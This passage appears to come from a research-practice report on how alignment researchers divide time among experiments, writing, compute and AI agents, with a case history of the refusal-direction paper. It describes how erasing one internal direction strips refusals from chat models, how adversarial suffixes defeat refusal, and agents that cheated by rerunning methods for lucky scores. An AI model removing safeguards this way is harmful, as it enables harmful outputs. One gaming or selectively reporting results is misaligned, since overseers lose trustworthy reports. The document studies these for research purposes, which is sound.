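Two journals also ran trials on their own articles. Betz, Giordano and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles*, tested repeated tweets from a small cardiology journal with a few hundred followers. *If I tweet will you cite later?* followed up a trial in which a public health journal used Twitter, Facebook and a blog. The table adds two trials that Branch and colleagues summarise. Its attention score combines mentions in news, blogs and social media.

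| Trial | Papers | Effect on attention | Effect on citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *If I tweet will you cite later?* | 130 | No difference in downloads | 4.1 against 3.7, not significant |
| European cardiology journals | 694 | Higher attention score | 12% more, disputed |
| *Cephalalgia*, a headache journal | 48 | Attention score of 56 against 8 | 11% to 19% more, significant in two databases of three |
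| Betz and colleagues | 162 | Attention score 60% higher | 26% fewer, not significant |
| Branch and colleagues | 550 | Attention score 81% higher | 7% to 12% more, not significant |

The European journals also made the promoted articles free to read for a day, which may by itself have increased citations. A critic pointed out that the journals' analysis had not allowed for how unevenly citations are distributed, and that the effect was no longer significant after correcting for this. Another trial, in chest surgery, reported a much larger benefit. An outside reanalysis found none, but the trial's authors stand by their result.

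Promotion clearly gets attention, at least when it comes from accounts that people follow. It may also add around 10% to citations, but most of these trials were too small to confirm that. Branch and colleagues calculate that they would have needed three to seven times as many tweeted papers to do so. For a paper that would otherwise get 12 citations, 10% is about one more.

Each tweet in the trial brought an average of 18 people to the paper. If our researchers can write a post in twenty minutes, that may be the easiest way for them to gain readers. But those people see the abstract next, and if it is confusing, both the visit and the time spent on the post are wasted.

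Citations may also be the wrong outcome to measure. Jingyi Qiu, Yan Chen, Alain Cohn and Alvin Roth ran a trial with nearly 600 economists who were looking for jobs. A dedicated account tweeted about each candidate's main paper, and a prominent economist in the same subfield shared the tweets for a random subset of candidates. *Social media promotion improves job market outcomes* reports that the shared tweets got 441% more views. Candidates in that subset received on average one more invitation to visit a department than the others, who received 5.4. Women in the subset received 0.9 more job offers than the other women, who received 3.

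The effect may have come from more than visibility. The University of Michigan's *Can a tweet become a job offer?* (2026) reports no significant effect on early interviews, only on the later stages of hiring. A commentary on the trial, *Improving the job market in economics (and beyond…)*, notes that an algorithm had matched candidates to economists with similar research, so recruiters could also learn from a shared post what kind of economist the candidate was. For a fellow who wants a job in alignment, a recommendation from the right senior researcher might similarly help more than many anonymous views.

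### Readability, code and citations

Most studies of readability do not use random assignment. Feld and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of writing quality and impact, and found that better-written papers had more impact in some, about the same in others and less in the rest. The results depended on the discipline and on how the researchers measured writing and impact.

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored a large set of preprints with a standard readability formula, which counts long sentences and long words as difficult. Among papers with no sign of help from a language model, those with more difficult prose were more likely to end up in a peer-reviewed journal or conference.

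Feld's editors made their papers slightly easier to read, lowering the school-grade level from 15.3 to 14.7 on a similar formula, and economists liked the edited papers more. This result and the correlation between harder prose and acceptance can both be true. An author with a complicated contribution, or long training in the field's vocabulary, writes longer sentences and also does work that reviewers accept, but adding long words to a simple paper won't help it. The correlation and the experiment point in opposite directions here, which is a good reason to distrust correlations between prose style and success, including those that favor clear writing.

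Released code is more consistently linked to citations than clear writing is. *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability* (2026) found that papers with public code at five large AI conferences between 2021 and 2025 averaged more than twice as many citations as those without. Zhou, Brunke and Tao (2023), in *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?*, found that the most cited 1% of NeurIPS papers from 2016 to 2021 consistently came with open code. *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022) found that machine learning papers whose results other people could reproduce were cited at a higher rate, though its sample largely reflected one researcher's personal interests.

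*The Role of Publicly Available Data in MICCAI Papers* (2019) found a similar pattern for data. In its review of 500 medical-imaging papers, those using public data got 61% more citations a year than those using only private data, with a 95% range of 28% to 110%. The review could not control for the authors' reputation and does not claim that public data caused the difference. *Position* acknowledges the same limits for code.

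Differences in reputation could account for the whole citation gap between papers that release code and papers that don't. Suppose that releasing code has no effect on citations, and that half of all papers come from strong groups, which average 40 citations per paper and release code 80% of the time. The other half come from weaker groups, which average 10 citations and release code 20% of the time. Papers with code would then average 34 citations, more than twice the average of 16 for papers without it.

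Strong groups have engineers to tidy a repository, colleagues who comment on drafts, and a famous name on the paper. Their projects may also finish early enough to leave time for cleaning up. Some of the causation may run the other way, because authors who expect a paper to do well have more reason to polish it and release the code. All of this applies to clear prose as much as to code. A better study would compare papers by the same authors with and without code, or offer a random half of the authors an engineer's help in preparing a release.

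Our researchers shouldn't expect releasing the detector's code to double their citations, but they have other reasons to release it. Without it, engineers can't install the detector and sceptics can't check the 93% figure.

### When anyone can have polished prose

A language model can now do in a few minutes most of what Feld's editors did in six hours. Liang et al. (2025) examined 1.1 million papers and preprints and estimated that by September 2024 language models had modified up to 22% of the text in computer science and up to 9% in mathematics.

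In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, Kusumegi and colleagues examined how scientists' output changed after they started using language models. They collected 2.1 million preprints up to June 2024 and flagged abstracts whose word choice resembled a language model's. After an author's first flagged paper, output rose by 36% on arXiv relative to similar authors without one, by 53% on the biology server bioRxiv, and by 60% on SSRN, which covers social science and law. They excluded the core AI fields to keep the boom in AI research from distorting the comparison. Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions gained the most, between 43% and 89%, probably because writing in English had been harder for them.

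The 36% rise in output on arXiv looks too large to come from faster writing alone. It means that each paper takes about 27% less time, so if a paper takes three months, one of them for writing, the language models of early 2024 would have had to save four-fifths of the writing time. Some of the saving may have come from coding or reading. Some of the rise may not come from the models, since researchers who were about to publish more may have been keener to try new tools, and an author who posts more papers has more chances to be flagged by the detector. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and say that a causal reading needs assumptions that are hard to satisfy.

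Their second finding is that difficult prose went with a lower chance of publication in papers with signs of language model use, but a higher chance in other papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for all 7,243 submissions to ICLR in 2024, which are the part of the data most relevant to alignment researchers.

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex machine-written language often disguises weak work. The correlation is consistent with that, but it could also arise because researchers who accept a model's first draft are just as careless with their experiments. The study also measured complexity, which isn't the same as clarity. Among the papers written with machine help, the plainer ones did better, so these results aren't evidence against a team asking a model to shorten its sentences and state the result first.

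Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, analysed 21 million abstracts from 2020 to 2024 and found that they shifted sharply in 2024 towards harder words and simpler sentences. The shift was stronger among researchers working in non-native English contexts. Lin and colleagues think it helps these researchers meet the demands of English-language journals but moves scientific writing further from the language of the public. Simpler sentences full of harder words may not help the official who has to understand the detector's false alarms.

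Good writing helps readers understand a paper, and readers have also taken it as a sign that the authors were careful. This second benefit is disappearing because careless authors can now produce equally polished prose. Feld's edited papers would also lose part of their advantage if every submission went through the same editor, since conference places are limited and the editing would no longer help one paper over another.

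Being understood matters as much as before, but now takes less work. Suppose, in the formula with 480 hours to divide, that a language model halves the writing time needed to reach a given share of readers, so that the constant falls from 60 hours to 30. The best writing time then falls from 173 hours to about 118, and the other 55 hours go to experiments. Writing time drops by about a third rather than half because each hour of writing now achieves more.

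The team would also spend those 118 hours differently. A language model can fix the sentence that reports 90% on model B, but it can't add that Ana dropped the cut-off answers unless somebody supplies that fact. The team still has to decide whether the paper is about the 93% or the failure on model C, and check that the text matches what they found. If readers can no longer judge care from the prose, they will need another sign of it, and Kusumegi and colleagues worry that reviewers will fall back on famous names and institutions, which would hurt students and independent researchers most. A team without a famous name can offer evidence that is easy to check, such as working code, raw outputs and a test that someone else could repeat in an afternoon.

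No experiment has tested whether the choice of claims has kept its value, and Feld's editors deliberately left the claims alone. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (November 2026) gives some indirect evidence that it has. The study looked beyond vocabulary to the diversity of topics within disciplines and the way papers connect to one another, and concluded that the systemic effect of language models on research is still limited. If so, they have changed how scientists word their papers more than what the papers are about. That could change quickly, since models can suggest claims as well as sentences, and the data in most of these studies predate the models researchers now use.

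In 2025, ICLR tried an AI agent that gave reviewers feedback on their reviews, and Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that specialised agents could check manuscripts for inconsistent methods and unsupported claims. If agents that read the whole paper, including the appendix, become common, authors may gain less from perfecting the abstract for reviewers and more from making sure that every number in the paper agrees with the code, though human readers would still start with the abstract.

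### The missing comparison

These studies measure what gatekeepers think and what other authors cite, but an alignment team mostly wants to know whether readers understood the claim, believed it for good reasons and did something useful with it. The nearest evidence on understanding is a 2021 experiment, cited by Feld and colleagues, in which undergraduates understood abstracts better after researchers had improved the writing. Undergraduates reading about physics or politics are in a very different position from an engineer deciding whether to install a lie detector.

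None of the studies compares an hour of writing with an hour of experiments, in alignment or any other field. Feld and colleagues show that a few hours of editing can be worthwhile, but a team can't tell from their results whether to take those hours from running baselines.

The design of their experiment could be adapted to test whether time late in a project is better spent on the write-up or on further experiments. Near the end of a project, the researchers would make two copies of the draft. One researcher would spend 20 hours on further experiments and add the results to the first copy, while another would spend 20 hours improving the writing of the second. Outside alignment researchers would each read one version and say what it claims, how far they believe it, and whether they would build on it. Some months later, someone would check which claims had held up. Because researchers differ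 in skill, the experiment would have to cover many projects, with a coin toss deciding who does which job in each.

Feld and colleagues got a usable answer from only 30 papers because they compared two versions of each paper, which removes most of the differences between projects. If judges of alignment projects were about as consistent as the economists who judged those papers, 30 projects would be enough to detect a difference of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The extra work would take 1,200 hours, about as much as two and a half of our researchers' twelve-week projects.

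## Surveys and time records on hours, compute and AI assistance

Neel Nanda sets a time limit at most stages of his selection process for the MATS fellowship, and these limits also serve as time budgets for alignment projects of different sizes.

### The time budget for Nanda's fellows

In the round with applications due in August 2025, each applicant spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a problem in mechanistic interpretability. They could spend up to two more hours writing an executive summary. About 32 of them joined a five-week online programme, which ended with a full-time two-week sprint in pairs. Nanda then chose about eight, based largely on their sprint projects, to spend twelve weeks in person writing a paper, again in pairs. Fellows often take an optional extension of 3 to 12 months to finish that paper, and some publish a second.

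| Stage | Hours per person | Set aside for writing |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 12 to 20, plus up to 2 | The 2 extra hours |
| Sprint | About 80 | Nothing specified |
| Research phase | 480 | Nothing specified |
| Extension | 3 to 12 months | Finishing the paper, and sometimes a second one |

The 480 hours come from MATS, which expects 40 hours a week for twelve weeks, and the sprint figure assumes the same working week.

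The two hours for the summary are 14% of a 14-hour application and 9% of a 22-hour one. Both figures understate the time spent writing, because applicants also produce the main write-up within the first 12 to 20 hours, and Nanda tells them not to rush it. Someone who spends three of 12 hours on the main write-up and two more on the summary spends five of 14 hours writing, or 36%, which is about the same share as one month of a twelve-week fellowship.

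The extension suggests that twelve weeks often isn't enough for both the research and a finished paper, and the conference calendar is part of the reason. The research phase for this round ended on 27 March 2026, and the NeurIPS deadline was 6 May. A pair who followed Nanda's advice to start distilling a month before the deadline would have started about ten days after the research phase ended. The next round kept the same selection stages and lengths, and had a similar gap. Ha (2025) announced in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* that its research phase would end on 21 August, five weeks before the ICLR deadline.

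The 2026 research phase began 121 days before the NeurIPS deadline, so a month of writing would have taken up a quarter of the time. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, surveyed 229 first authors of papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. The median project took 123 days, close to the 121 available here, and had four contributors. Two fellows who plan to finish in 84 days expect to take about a third less time than that with half as many people.

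Fellows may also plan less writing time because they expect an extension. In its call for the winter 2027 fellowship, MATS offers extensions of 6 to 12 months and says that more than 80% of fellows who apply get one. A fellow in week eight therefore has little reason to stop experimenting. Those who are refused, fewer than one in five, may never publish their work if they have no draft by then. The autumn 2026 fellowship was also shorter, at ten weeks, so four weeks of writing would have taken up 40% of it.

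Feedback on drafts is scarce too. Nanda meets each pair for an hour and a half a week, or 18 hours over the research phase, while the pair works 960 hours. Spending three of his 18 hours on a draft would use a sixth of the meeting time, so pairs have a good reason to show him an outline first and get comments on the full text from other fellows.

### How researchers spend their weeks

Few good figures exist on how alignment researchers divide their week between coding, waiting for runs, analysis and writing. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI companies track how their researchers allocate their time, and that outside organisations build time-tracking software. The paper's reason is that automation could change what researchers do all day, for example by moving them from running experiments to checking that the experiments were designed and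 run correctly.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of documented workweeks its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, through hiring and existing staff changing projects. The figure is a total for the whole research area, so it doesn't show how much of that time went into writing.

A study from outside alignment gives some idea of where experimental time goes. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the evaluation non-profit METR estimated how much human work went into a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It interviewed two of the most active contributors and also had an AI model estimate the effort. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, and the contributors said that most of the time went into ideas that didn't work.

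If that is also true of our two researchers, most of the hours they spend on experiments won't show up in the paper on the lie detector. A finished paper is therefore a poor guide to how long the work took. A new fellow who reads a paper with twelve experiments and schedules only enough time for twelve will run out of time.

### Academic, fellowship and independent compute

Access to compute is better documented. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 50 academics at 35 institutions about the compute they could use for their own projects. The typical respondent could use four GPUs (graphics chips) for days at a time, and those with more access could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. Of those who answered, 85% had no budget for cloud compute. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster 3 out of 5 or lower.

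Khandelwal and colleagues also measured how long it would take to train well-known models from scratch on such hardware, after tuning the software for speed. The table gives some of their results for Pythia, a family of open language models that researchers often study. Sizes are in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Model size | One desktop GPU (RTX 3090) | Four A100s | Eight H100s |
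|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 41 days | 3 days | 1 day |
| 410 million | 151 days | 12 days | 3 days |
| 1 billion | 370 days | 18 days | 4 days |
| 2.8 billion | 1,515 days | 71 days | 15 days |
| 6.9 billion | Not possible | 170 days | 32 days |

With four A100s, a pair of fellows could train the 2.8-billion-parameter model once in twelve weeks, with 13 days left if nothing crashed. In that time they could instead train the 1-billion-parameter model four times, enough for a main result, a baseline and two repeats. In projects like these, the number of runs is nearly fixed in advance, so the researchers have to decide what they will claim in the paper before they start the first run.

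Our lie detector needs much less compute, because it works on models that other people have already trained. Much interpretability work also uses existing models. In the survey, 57% of the academics used their GPUs to analyse models, and 17% trained models of under a billion parameters from scratch. Adjusting an existing model can also take little compute. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner allowed about 30 minutes on one GPU to retrain models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Projects need a lot of compute when they have to train a new model from scratch, for example to test whether filtering the training data prevents a behaviour.

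Newer figures are patchy. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (November 2026) still relies on a 2024 survey for academics' access to compute. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) counted the GPUs reported in papers at leading conferences on natural language processing. The share of papers using a single GPU fell, the share using 3 to 16 rose, and papers using more than 32 stayed rare. But only 25% to 42% of papers, depending on the conference, gave both the model and the number of GPUs, and authors with very little or very much hardware may be less willing to mention it. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports that institutions there had an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users in 2024, or about one for every three users.

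Fellows' compute budgets have grown faster. MATS offered $12,000 of compute for the twelve weeks of summer 2026 and $8,000 a month that autumn. For winter 2027 it offers up to $16,000 a month in technical tracks and up to $8,000 a month in the others. Its admissions page lists $24,000 in total, which matches three months at the lower rate, so a technical fellow might get up to $48,000 over the same three months.

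Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of reserving eight A100s on Amazon's cloud for five years at about $650,000, or $1.85 per chip per hour. At that rate, $12,000 would keep about three A100s running throughout a fellowship, and $48,000 about thirteen. Short rentals have different prices, so these figures are rough. Still, a technical fellow in 2027 could have more compute than most of the academics surveyed in 2024.

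None of these figures describes independent researchers, who have to obtain their own GPUs. An RTX 3090, which cost about $1,300 in 2024, has enough memory for a detector project on a small open model but would need a year to train a 1-billion-parameter model. Compute therefore limits which questions independent researchers can ask more than it limits how they divide their hours afterwards.

Hao and colleagues found that papers whose authors had more compute were cited more. Groups with more compute tend to have other advantages too, as do groups that release code, so this doesn't show that an extra GPU would help our team more than a clearer abstract would.

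### Waiting time as writing time

Even in interpretability, experiments can slow down sharply partway through a project. The forum post *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* describes a team working on parameter decomposition, splitting a network's weights into parts that each do something identifiable. The researchers spent most of their time repeatedly training toy models with many different settings, studying the metrics to work out what was going wrong, and then trying more settings or changing the training method. Each batch of runs took less than an hour.

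Two months later, the team had moved from toy models to real ones, according to an update to the post. Jobs now took more than three hours, the metrics were less clear, and the researchers spent more time thinking about which variants were worth running. The estimate in the first version of the post was that better AI tooling could make the work 3 to 5 times faster than a year earlier. In the update, this was lowered to 1.5 to 2 times.

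Longer runs leave more time for writing. During a 45-minute batch, a researcher barely has time to get back into the draft, but three hours is long enough to write most of a methods section. A fellow who spent an hour on the draft during one three-hour run on each of 40 working days would do 40 hours of writing in eight weeks, a quarter of Nanda's month, without delaying an experiment.

Queues for GPUs give people more time to write. One academic told Khandelwal and colleagues that waits could last two or three days, and another said they were much longer near deadlines. Teams on a shared cluster should therefore submit their last large jobs well before a deadline and write while they wait.

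Not all waiting time is available for writing. The fellow may need to prepare the next run, and can't write the results section until the results are in. Runs that finish overnight leave no gap in the working day. Supervising agents may also fill the gaps. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once during peak use. A researcher answering questions from four agents may have less uninterrupted time than one waiting for a single slow job.

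### Where agents help and where they don't

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3, which would turn 27 hours into anything from 12 to 62.

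Even 12 hours would cover most of the confirmatory experiments on our list, such as the length check or an ablation. But agents succeed less often in daily research. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. Part of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

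Success rates vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports 29% for building training and evaluation environments. The 29% figure matters for alignment researchers because they build many evaluations. OpenAI's "communication" tasks may be mostly short updates, so the 69% may not hold for writing papers.

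TechRadar also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Delegating a task therefore saves time only if checking the result is quick enough. Suppose the missing baseline would take one of our researchers three hours, an agent succeeds 46% of the time, and a failed attempt leaves nothing useful. If checking the agent's work takes half an hour, delegating takes an average of 2.1 hours of the researcher's time and saves almost one. If checking takes an hour and a half, the average rises to 3.1 hours, and the researcher would do better to build the baseline themselves. Delegating breaks even at about 1.4 hours of checking. A researcher who skips the check appears to save the full three hours but may put a broken baseline in the paper.

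Chen and colleagues give the most detailed account of agents doing alignment research. In August 2026 they described teams of five agents, each team trying to reduce one measurable failure, such as deception or flattery, in a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it and posted the score for the others, and continued for up to 48 hours. Across ten failures, the best methods reduced the problem on tests the agents had never seen and in larger models.

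The agents' methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while six researchers' proposals closed 20% on average. These figures overstate the difference because the 85% comes from each run's best method. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. The researchers also couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents chose the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

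The agents also had to write a short paper before each run, with a motivation, related work and a full description of the method, but no results. The system froze this text so that the agent couldn't change it afterwards, and a second AI model rejected the method if the code didn't match the paper or the paper left out an important detail. Chen and colleagues required these papers because the agents tried 1,601 methods, far more than a person could check by rerunning them. Peyton Jones advises writing the paper before doing the research, which is much easier when an agent can draft it in minutes.

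Sharing results also seems to have helped the agents. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where agents read each other's findings, the agents closed 17% of the gap on flattery, down from 23%. Each condition ran only once, so the drop could be chance, but it is one of the few pieces of evidence that communication within a research team improves the research.

Models are weaker at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher, and most models were close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points.

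The 77% figure also overstates how often researchers agreed overall. Before they discussed the proposals, they agreed only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement was 68% among judgements they were confident about, and 77% once Baig and colleagues kept only pairs with clearly different scores. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models had used little computation, so neither may have performed at their best.

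METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Our researchers could let an agent run the length check, but they should be wary of letting it decide whether that is the experiment that matters.

### Whether experiments or explanation become scarce

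These results support two opposite predictions about how a team should divide its time. One is that experiments are becoming easier to run, so explanation will be the bottleneck. The other is that a model can draft the paper in minutes, so compute and checking will be the bottlenecks.

The costs reported by Chen and colleagues support the first prediction for small, measurable problems. An agent costs about $4 an hour, excluding the GPU, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960 and produce about 150 methods. If a researcher spends ten minutes reading about each method, the reading takes 25 hours and costs $3,750 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid people. That is nearly four times the cost of the agents, so a clear summary that halved the reading time would save more than the agents cost.

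By contrast, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, at list prices. A fellow with $12,000 for the summer could keep that up for five days, and one with $48,000 for twenty. OpenAI also asked its research staff how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 30%. In a separate question about headcount, it was 40%. The staff evidently find agents very useful, but their teams have compute to give up, whereas a fellow may have to pay for agents out of the budget for experiments.

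The formula from the earlier calculation put the best writing time at 173 of 480 hours. That might fall to about 118 hours if a model makes the writing twice as productive, or rise to about 220 if agents make only the experiments twice as productive. If both become twice as productive, it would be about 157 hours. A team whose agents help equally with both therefore has little reason to change the overall split, although people's work within each part may change a good deal.

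In both the experiments and the write-up, people would probably spend a larger share of their time on checking and on choosing claims. In METR's speed contest, METR found that apparent gains by two older models were noise. Chen and colleagues flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those the agent had simply rerun the same method to get a better score by chance. If one of our researchers' agents tried 30 versions of the detector on model C and reported only the best, the apparent progress might be luck. Somebody would have to notice this, run a fresh test and say in the paper how many versions the agent tried. The two predictions disagree partly because this work can be classed as either experiment or writing, and whichever category includes it looks scarcer.

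The best division of effort also depends on the project. Where an experiment takes half an hour on one GPU and has a clear score, results will accumulate faster than people can absorb them, so time spent explaining them becomes more valuable. A team that has to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on four A100s can still complete only one run in a fellowship, however good its AI agents are. That team can have a polished draft early and may still be waiting for evidence in week eleven.

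### How reliable the self-reports are

Most of these figures are self-reported and can be far off. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR examined the company's internal data and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The polls measure individual speed rather than model progress, and faster employees may spend the time they save waiting for compute or for each other. METR also called the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into answering.

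Recent experience can also distort estimates. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* attributes an overestimate to the previous 6 to 12 months of work, which had been unusually easy to speed up. Memories of writing hours may be distorted in the same way. Someone surveyed the week after a deadline will remember the all-night edits, but by the middle of the next project they may have forgotten the month they spent on the paper.

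The samples have their own biases. Khandelwal and colleagues found respondents through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, and about 60% were PhD students. Even if the 50 respondents had been a random sample, the true share without a cloud budget could be from about 73% to 92%. Hao and colleagues surveyed paper authors, which leaves out projects that never produced a paper, including any that ran out of time for the write-up. The question about giving up compute or headcount went to 101 people, all at OpenAI, whose agents, budgets and colleagues are very different from a student group's.

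Our two researchers could get better figures for their own project by noting every half hour what they are doing, which would take a minute or two a day. They should record the computer's activity separately from their own. If a survey asks for percentages that add up to 100, a fellow who drafts the introduction during a three-hour run has to count that time as either waiting or writing. Two people with identical weeks could then give answers that differ by several hours.

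## Five projects and what their authors spent effort on

Research teams rarely publish records of their hours, and the teams behind these five well-known projects did not publish any. They left dated versions of their papers, arguments in comment threads and, sometimes, recollections from years later. This is enough to reconstruct the order of events, but how they divided their effort is mostly an inference from what changed between versions.

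### The refusal paper and its forum post

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that one direction controlled refusal in each of 13 open models. A direction here is a particular pattern across the numbers that pass from layer to layer. Erasing it took little compute and made the models answer harmful requests. The models also refused harmless requests when the researchers added the direction, and one replied that listing five books about machine learning would be unethical.

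To find the direction, they ran harmful and harmless instructions through a model, averaged its internal activity over each set, and subtracted one average from the other. This gave a candidate at every layer, and they kept the one that worked best on a separate set of harmful instructions. If r is the direction scaled to length one and x is the activity at some point in the network, erasing the direction means replacing x with x − (x·r)r. They could also build the change into the model's weights without retraining.

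The project began as an attempt to trace the whole circuit behind refusal. On 8 December 2023 Andy Arditi, posting as andyrdt (2023), reported in *Refusal mechanisms* that a small set of attention heads, components that carry information between words, could make Llama 2 refuse harmless requests. But when the researchers switched those heads off, the model still refused harmful requests, so it had other routes to refusal. Arditi and Obeso continued the search that winter at MATS under Neel Nanda's supervision. They found a rough outline of a circuit but gained little insight from it. In a review beneath the forum post that followed, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Nanda calls the single direction a fallback idea that Arditi built from partial results.

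Arditi, Obeso and colleagues published that post on 27 April 2024 and described it as a preview of a paper. The paper reached arXiv 51 days later, on 17 June. The team revised it on 15 July and 30 October, and it appeared at NeurIPS that year. Comparing the post with the final paper shows what the team added.

| | Forum post, April 2024 | Final paper, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Main tests | Erasing the direction on 100 harmful instructions and adding it on 128 harmless ones | The same two tests, across 13 models |
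| Other ways of defeating refusal | No comparison | Comparison on a standard benchmark |
| Damage to other abilities | No measurement | Standard tests of the altered models |
| Nonsense suffixes that defeat refusal | Left out for brevity | An analysis of how they work |
| Earlier research | A section added after complaints | A full discussion |

Most of the additions are confirmatory experiments of the kind Nanda recommends during distillation, but the suffix analysis is an exception. Adding certain strings of apparent gibberish to a harmful request makes a model comply. Arditi explained in the comments, before the paper existed, that with such a suffix the refusal direction stays strong over the words of the request but fades by the time the model begins its answer. A random suffix of the same length has a much weaker effect. The team had already done much of this work and left it out to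 keep the post short, so adding it to the paper took more writing than experimenting.

The NeurIPS deadline that year was 22 May, 25 days after the post. The team probably ran many of the missing tests in those weeks, although nobody has said so. According to the post's list of contributions, Arditi discovered the effect, ran the experiments with Obeso and wrote most of the text, so the main writer knew the experiments first-hand.

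The post drew useful criticism within two days. One critic said that an earlier paper on steering models through their internal activity had already shown the same thing. Arditi disagreed, because the relevant section covered one model and didn't report bypassing refusal. The earlier team had also released a notebook that bypassed refusal for one prompt on one model, but Arditi's team hadn't known about it. Arditi apologised for publishing without a section on related work, and the team added one. Other readers wanted evidence that the altered models still worked properly. Arditi agreed, but said the team had already planned those tests.

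Other people also began using the result before the paper came out. On 11 May, two weeks after the post, someone published an account of applying the technique to an agent built on Llama 3 70B. If the team had published nothing until June, that work would probably have started at least five weeks later.

Nanda writes in his review that the paper became his most cited from MATS, with over 400 citations, and inspired some research at all the leading laboratories. About 5,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face had "abliterated" in their names, a term for an adaptation of the paper's technique. He had not expected any of this, because he considered it standard wisdom that many concepts correspond to single directions. He had also wrongly assumed that few people would want the jailbreak, since cheap fine-tuning could already remove a model's safeguards. He now thinks the jailbreak captured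 people's imaginations because it was a practical use of interpretability that would be hard to fake. He also thinks jailbroken open models would have existed without the paper.

The word "single" in the title has held up less well. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are too vague or beyond the model's abilities. Typical pairs of directions scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and several scored close to 0, on a scale where 1 means the two directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. When Joad and colleagues erased the safety direction, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts in the categories unrelated to safety.

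Their results also explain why the first account looked convincing. Adding any of the 11 directions raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in nearly the same proportions. The directions differed mainly in how they made a model refuse, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing details. *Minionese* (2026) describes two further complications from 2025. One group found families of directions that can control refusal, and another separated a model's recognition of harm from its decision to refuse. Arditi and colleagues had warned in their post that their direction might stand for something like "harm" or "danger".

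A few dozen requests that models refuse for reasons other than harm might have been enough for a first look at the other directions in 2024, since Joad and colleagues estimated each direction from only 32 prompts of each type. The experiment would have taken little effort, but it is obvious only in hindsight. The jailbreak would still have worked, because erasing the original direction does remove most refusals on safety grounds, so the result would have changed the paper's title more than how people used the paper.

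### Carlini's membership inference paper

A membership inference attack is an attempt to tell whether a particular record, such as one patient's scan, was in a model's training data. Auditors use these attacks to measure how much private information a model leaks. In December 2021, Carlini, Chien and colleagues argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that researchers had been scoring these attacks wrongly.

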